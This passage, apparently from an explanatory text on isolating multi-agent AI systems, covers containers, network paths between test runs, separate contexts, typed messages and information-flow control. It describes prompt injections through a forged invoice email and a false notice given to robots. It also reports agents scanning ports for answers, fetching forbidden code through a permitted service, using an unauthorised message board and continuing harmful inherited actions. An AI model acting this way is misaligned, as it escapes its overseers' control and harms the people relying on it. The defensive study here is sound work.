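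WebAssembly tools can start quickly. In *Kirin* (2026), their slowest starts were five times faster than Docker's for a very simple program. However, someone has to compile each tool for WebAssembly. This is practical for a currency converter but much harder for a coding agent, which may need any compiler, test program or shell command that a project uses.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A project at Anthropic in February 2026 gave each of its 16 agents a separate container. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

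The agents' only shared workspace was a Git repository. Each session followed the same steps:

1. The harness, the program that ran the agents, started a new container, and the agent copied the repository into it.
2. The agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another.
3. The agent did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, sent its own to the repository and deleted its claim.
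4. The harness started the next session in a fresh container.

Carlini once saw an agent accidentally end its own loop by running a command that killed every copy of the shell. Such a command can normally kill only processes in its own container. If all 16 loops had run under one user account on the same machine, the command could have stopped the whole project.

The containers added almost no overhead. At the 0.57 seconds per start that Moore and Zenla report for Docker, 2,000 starts take 19 minutes in total. Even booting Firecracker microVMs would have taken only about five minutes per agent over the two weeks.

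Carlini's agents used a separate claim for each task. This worked better than Cursor's single shared lock because an agent that kept a claim too long blocked only that task.

Separate containers did not prevent conflicts in the repository. While there were hundreds of failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. But building Linux was a single large task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have. To solve this, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, build most of Linux. Each agent's version of the new compiler built a different random selection of the remaining files, so the agents found different bugs.

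Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests. The finished compiler still needed GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker were unreliable. He attributes these limits to the model, and a stronger boundary between agents would not have removed them.

### Containers that can reach each other

Carlini's agents shared a repository on purpose, but containers can also have connections that nobody intended. In September 2026, Tencent's Zhuque Lab published an audit of 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers systems for testing agents, where each run is supposed to be independent.

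The researchers started two containers with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent, and Docker put both on the same network. They then started a web service in container A, gave it a freshly generated piece of text, and requested that text from container B. All three texts they tried arrived intact. A request made before container A had sent anything failed, which shows that B did not already have a copy. The containers shared no folder. When the researchers disabled B's network, the transfer failed, but B could still run commands.

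The researchers gave B the address of A and did not use a model, so the test shows that a path existed but doesn't show whether agents would find it. Finding it may not be hard, though. Huang and colleagues saw DeepSeek's agents scan ports and services for places to get answers to their tasks.

Harbor, another system for running agent tests, also uses Docker but creates a separate network for each run. In the same kind of test, A could read its own text, but B's request to A timed out. One network setting can therefore determine whether two containers can communicate, and a description such as "each agent runs in its own container" omits that setting.

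The audit found other differences above the network level:

- A web-browsing test called WebArena can give runs separate browser sessions but the same website and accounts. A note that one agent leaves on the site may be visible to another.
- The scoring program of SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, gave each attempt its own results file but reused one working folder, so a later attempt could overwrite an earlier one's data.
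- A customer-service test, τ-bench, loaded a fresh copy of its shop data for each run, and the researchers found no connection between the copies.

Wu and colleagues recommend a separate network for each run, a separate working folder for each attempt, and a routine test in which one run writes a new piece of text and another tries to read it. The test should include runs that start after the first has ended, because files and accounts can outlast a container. The researchers confirmed that disabling the network blocked the transfer, but they did not otherwise measure how well these proposals work.

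Putting containers on separate networks blocks only direct communication between their agents. If two containers can both reach an outside service that accepts messages, their agents can communicate there. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, into OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board in 2026. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. It is still unclear how the agents first found the board.

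Turning off the network completely would close these paths, but many agents need the network to install software or look things up. DSec instead gives each sandbox a list of permitted services, which might include the main library of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript. Agents can still use a permitted service to get things the operator didn't intend to allow. Some of DeepSeek's agents used a service for downloading Go packages to fetch existing code from GitHub, when their task was to write that code themselves.

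## Separate contexts and checked messages between agents

Agents that work together have to exchange text, and a container or virtual machine can't check what the text means. Suppose a small company runs two agents in separate virtual machines. A mail agent reads incoming messages, and a payments agent pays invoices. Norwood, a paper supplier, emails an invoice for 480 euros. Below the invoice, the email quotes an older message about a furniture order: "As agreed, please pay half now and half on delivery."

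The mail agent forwards the whole email, and the payments agent pays 240 euros. Both virtual machines worked as intended. A fraudster could send a prompt injection the same way, which is text written to make an agent follow somebody else's instructions. The email might say that the manager has approved the invoice and that the money should go to a new account.

Developers can reduce both risks by limiting what enters each agent's context, what the agent can look up, what form its messages take and what it can do with outside text.

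### A fresh context for each task

The payments agent doesn't need the whole email to pay an invoice. The runtime can give it a new context for each payment:

1. The mail agent extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date.
2. The runtime starts a context that contains the payments agent's standing instructions and these four items.
3. After the payment, the runtime records the result and discards the context.

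The remark about paying half stays with the mail agent, and nothing from this invoice can affect the next one. Pirch and colleagues propose isolating individual tool calls in the same way, so that each tool would get only the data it needs.

Separate contexts also help when two sets of instructions conflict by accident. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) gave an assistant two add-on apps, one for writing fiction, with instructions to be imaginative, and one for diagnosing symptoms, with instructions to be objective. When a user reported fatigue and pain, an assistant with both apps in one context mixed possible causes with a story about "a mysterious entity known as Fatigue". The paper's own system, also called IsolateGPT, gives each app its own context, memory and instance of the model. It ran only the medical app and returned an ordinary list of possible conditions.

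In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested separate contexts as a defense against a prompt injection. Two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in a fridge. Normally, a single call to GPT-4o-mini received both robots' observations and chose an action for each. The researchers added a false notice to Alice's observations, saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that the robots should break them.

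With the shared call, Bob acted on the notice in Alice's observations in three of five runs. With a separate call for each robot, Bob did so in none of five. Alice still followed the notice, so separating the calls stopped the instruction from spreading but didn't make either robot resistant to it. The order of the observations also mattered, since a notice in Bob's observations, which came after Alice's in the shared prompt, never affected Alice.

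These samples are very small. If separating the calls made no difference, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group one time in 12. But in an earlier phase, the researchers ran the shared arrangement five times and Bob acted on the notice every time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is much less certain how well the separation works, because a true rate as high as 45% could produce no cases in five runs.

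The robots still shared a memory. In another test, the notice said that the egg was leaking salmonella onto the food Bob was moving. This story got into the shared memory in all five runs, and in one, Bob finished its task and then broke the egg.

### Stores divided by owner

In the payments example, the mail agent's store would hold notes about correspondents and conversations. The payments agent's store would hold approved suppliers, their bank accounts and past payments. When an agent asks for a note, the runtime checks which agent is asking and searches only that agent's store. If the mail agent saves a note that Norwood accepts payment in halves, the payments agent can't retrieve it, even months later.

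The runtime should identify each agent by its process or connection, because a model could put the wrong name in a request. If several people use the same agents, each person also needs a separate store. Separate stores would have kept one hospital user's definition of "last year" out of another's answer in the contamination experiment.

Agents sometimes need a fact from another agent's store. In IsolateGPT, they must request it through a central program called the hub, which keeps a record of the user's interactions with all the apps. The hub passes data from this record to an app only if the user agrees.

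Wu, Roesner and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which a user tells a medical app about recent heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma, then later uses a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description called for any personal information already on record. With a shared context, the assistant included all three conditions in the flight booking. IsolateGPT first displayed a permission prompt, and the user refused. The user's name and email address, already given to the medical app, then had to be requested again for the travel app.

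### Narrow messages in place of free text

An agent can also mislead another through a message that it has every right to send. A narrow format leaves less room for this. The payments agent might accept only requests with these fields:

| Field | Accepted values |
| --- | --- |
| Supplier | A number from the list of approved suppliers |
| Invoice | Up to 12 letters and digits |
| Amount | A whole number of cents |
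| Due date | A date |

None of these fields can hold "half now and half on delivery" or "the manager has approved this". There is no field for a bank account either, because the payments agent looks up the account in its own store.

IsolateGPT's apps exchange messages in this way. If an email app needs a file from a cloud drive app, the exchange goes through these steps:

1. The email app asks the hub for help with a type of task, without learning which app will do it.
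2. The hub replies with the formats for the request and the answer.
3. The email app fills in the request, and the hub passes it on if the user agrees.
4. The drive app's side checks the format and drops the request if it is malformed. Otherwise the drive app finds the file.
5. The hub returns the answer, again with the user's consent.

In IsolateGPT, ordinary code sends and checks the messages between apps, so one app's model never communicates directly with another's. Code can reliably check a date or a whole number, but it can't detect a hidden instruction in a free-text field. For those fields, IsolateGPT depends on the user, who sees a warning if the request wasn't part of the hub's original plan.

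Wu, Roesner and colleagues tried 1,598 attacks with GPT-4, and 20.2% succeeded against the assistant with a shared context. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, each of which carried a warning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted warnings but didn't measure how users responded to them. If users approved every request, up to 7.6% of the attacks might succeed. Because the test included only attacks, it also can't show how often the same warning would interrupt legitimate work.

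The isolation had little effect on ordinary results. Both systems gave correct final answers in all the tests with one app or several independent apps, and scored 95% when apps had to work together. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the queries.

A narrow format can't correct a wrong value. If the mail agent misreads the email and enters 24,000 cents, the request is still valid and the payments agent pays half the correct amount.

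### Labels and rules outside the model

A format also doesn't show where a value came from. To pay new suppliers, the company would have to add a field for the bank account, and a forged email could fill that field with a valid account number.

Information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, deals with this by labelling data. The labels stay attached when a program copies or combines the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. In the payments example, the labels might be:

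| Data | Source | Trusted | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request to pay Norwood | Company's owner | Yes | Owner, accountant |
| Purchase order | Company's records | Yes | Accountant, warehouse manager |
| Email with the invoice | Outside sender | No | Owner, accountant |

If an agent summarizes the purchase order and the email, the whole summary is untrusted because part of it is. Only the accountant may read the summary, because no one else may read both sources.

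This causes a problem for agents, because anything in a model's context can influence its output. Once the payments agent has read the email, the runtime has to treat all its later decisions as untrusted. A rule against untrusted payments would then stop it from paying anyone. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the main context:

1. The owner asks the payments agent to pay Norwood's latest invoice, and the runtime labels the request as trusted.
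2. The mail tool returns the email. The runtime labels it as untrusted, stores it under the name email_0, and gives the model only the name.
3. The model asks for the amount in email_0. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a whole number. The runtime stores this as amount_0 and labels it as untrusted.
4. The model outputs a call to pay Norwood amount_0. The runtime fills in the number and checks the company's rules before it makes the payment.

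A rule might require the decision to pay and the recipient to come from trusted sources, but allow the amount to come from an email if it matches the purchase order. The runtime enforces the rule in ordinary code, whatever the model outputs. This rule would also have blocked the payment of 240 euros, because the purchase order is for 480.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES does. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model writes the entire plan as a short program in restricted Python, based only on the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools, while a second model extracts values from emails and other data. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks them at every tool call. An injected instruction can change a value, but it can't add a step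 to the plan. In FIDES, the model chooses each step as it goes and can read trusted results.

Researchers tested FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, with task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's.

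When FIDES ran with its rules switched off, its extra steps reduced task success by 6.3% relative to a basic agent. With the rules enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, probably because a basic agent loses permission to act as soon as it reads something untrusted. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the extra steps better.

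CaMeL checks its rules only when a tool is about to run, so if a plan pays three invoices and the third payment breaks a rule, the first two have already gone out. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL to verify plans before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this is difficult in Python, where a variable's type can change while a program runs, and suggests a language with the labels built in.

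The labels in FIDES and CaMeL, like those in ClawMMU, don't show whether data is correct. Costa and colleagues also allow rules that accept an untrusted answer if it is short enough. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold a hidden instruction. But if the question is whether to pay an invoice, a fraudster who controls that answer can still get the invoice paid.

FIDES also doesn't stop outsiders from inferring private information from an agent's behaviour. If the agent pays early only when the company has plenty of cash, a supplier who is paid early learns something about the company's bank balance.

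### Errors that grow along a chain

Many systems pass work through more than two agents. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested a chain of four. A planner passed work to an executor, a specialist and finally a validator, all running on GPT-4o-mini with separate working contexts. Wang gave the planner misleading content, such as a false fact or an unwanted preference, and checked each agent's output in 100 runs:

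| Agent | Runs with contaminated output |
| --- | --- |
| Planner | 40 |
| Executor | 47 |
| Specialist | 72 |
| Validator | 75 |

Separate contexts weren't enough, because the agents could still affect each other through messages, tool results and a shared list of tools. In at least 35 runs, the planner's output looked clean but the last agent's was contaminated, so checking only the planner's output would have missed the problem.

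Wang then added a check at every boundary between agents, which reduced contamination of the final output from 75% to 0% in another 100 runs. A different method, which looked for unusual behaviour, reduced contamination to 4% in a further 100 runs.

The 0% is the best that such a check could achieve, because the program compared the agents' work with reference outputs that Wang had produced before adding the misleading content. A company that already had the right answers wouldn't need the agents. Even with the boundary check, at least one agent was affected in 60% of the runs. If that agent could make payments, it might act on the error before the next check removed it.

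A runtime without reference outputs can use a fresh model call to check an answer. In a separate test on single agents, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79% across eight models, and by less than 40% for half of them. It worked better on false facts than on preferences, for which the checking model has nothing to compare against. A check in the same context as the original answer was less reliable. It made no difference with GPT-4o-mini, and with Claude Sonnet 4 contaminated runs rose from 14 to 16 out of 20, which could be chance.

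Wang also tested fresh contexts without any other check and found that contamination fell from 75% to 50%. This test used four scenarios with 25 variations each, so the whole improvement may have come from one scenario.

A payments agent can check what it receives more easily than most agents can, because it can compare an invoice with the company's purchase order and delivery note, which the mail agent can't change. An agent that summarises research or recommends software usually has no similar independent records to check against.

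### Taking over unfinished work

A runtime may also give one agent another's whole work history, for instance when a new agent takes over from one that has crashed. If the old agent handled payments and was about to pay an unapproved account, the new one gets a history in which that payment looks like the next step of a job already under way.

Wu and colleagues at Tencent, whose audit of network paths appears in the previous section, built a benchmark called RogueHandoff-20 to test this. Each of its 20 scenarios gave an agent tools for inspecting a situation, a tool that could do harm and a tool that could resolve the matter safely. The researchers ran each scenario in three ways. The agent got a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, or a history in which another agent had accepted the harmful request and was about to carry it out. With the history, the only new instruction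 was "Continue". The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the agent did harm:

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

Comparing 0–5% with 40–95% overstates the effect of inheriting a history, because the histories contained a harmful request and the normal tasks didn't. A fairer comparison is with the direct request, over which the history added between 5 and 45 percentage points. The 5 points for Qwen amount to a single scenario.

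The researchers also generated the histories with a version of Qwen that had weakened safeguards, so the results don't show how often a real agent would leave such a history behind. They ran each scenario only once per condition, and although none of the 20 normal tasks led to harm, the true rate could still be almost 14%. Each test involved only one handover, so the tests don't show that harm would spread through a group of agents.

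Other tests used shortened histories. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 where the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it ended partway through text or reasoning. DeepSeek did no harm in these tests, but it never resolved the matter safely either. In all 60 it ran out of time or left the task unfinished.

When one agent takes over from another, the runtime should probably pass on the facts and remove any action that was about to run. The new payments agent would learn that Norwood's invoice is unpaid but have to prepare the payment again under the current rules. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend reauthorising every consequential action at a handover, though they haven't tested how much this helps.

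### What agents lose when they share less

Strict separation can cause mistakes that collaboration would have prevented. Suppose Norwood's email had ended with "we've cancelled this order, so please ignore the invoice". A payments agent that gets only a supplier, an invoice number, an amount and a date would still pay 480 euros for paper that will never arrive, while one that read the whole email could have withheld the payment.

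Some tasks are impossible under strict separation. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent can't choose its actions until it has read the list, so the text on the list has to influence what it does. Paying a known supplier is easier to protect, because the steps are the same whatever the email says.

Beyond the figures for IsolateGPT and FIDES, measurements of how isolation affects performance are patchy. In the robot study, the team completed 80% of its task with a shared call and 60% with separate calls, but both figures come from only five runs each, during an attack. Nagaraja and colleagues expect that giving each robot its own memory would worsen coordination, but they didn't test it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which defences against instructions that spread between agents also impaired collaboration.

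Agents still don't have to share everything. The company could add a status field to the payment request, with the options "valid", "disputed" and "cancelled". Norwood's cancellation would then reach the payments agent, but the remark about paying half still wouldn't. Similarly, FIDES hides a tool's result from the model only if the result would make the context less trusted or more confidential. In the earlier test with five simulated users, a system that decided who could read each lesson improved task success more than a store open to everyone did.

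The drawback is that designers have to decide in advance what agents may share, and they will miss cases. A runtime can ask the user about the rest, but people who see too many permission requests start approving them without reading. IsolateGPT lets users give lasting permission for routine exchanges between apps, but still requires consent before an app sends an email or buys something. A company that pays hundreds of invoices a month would still get too many requests. It could let the runtime pay any invoice that matches a purchase order and a delivery note, and have the accountant look at the others.
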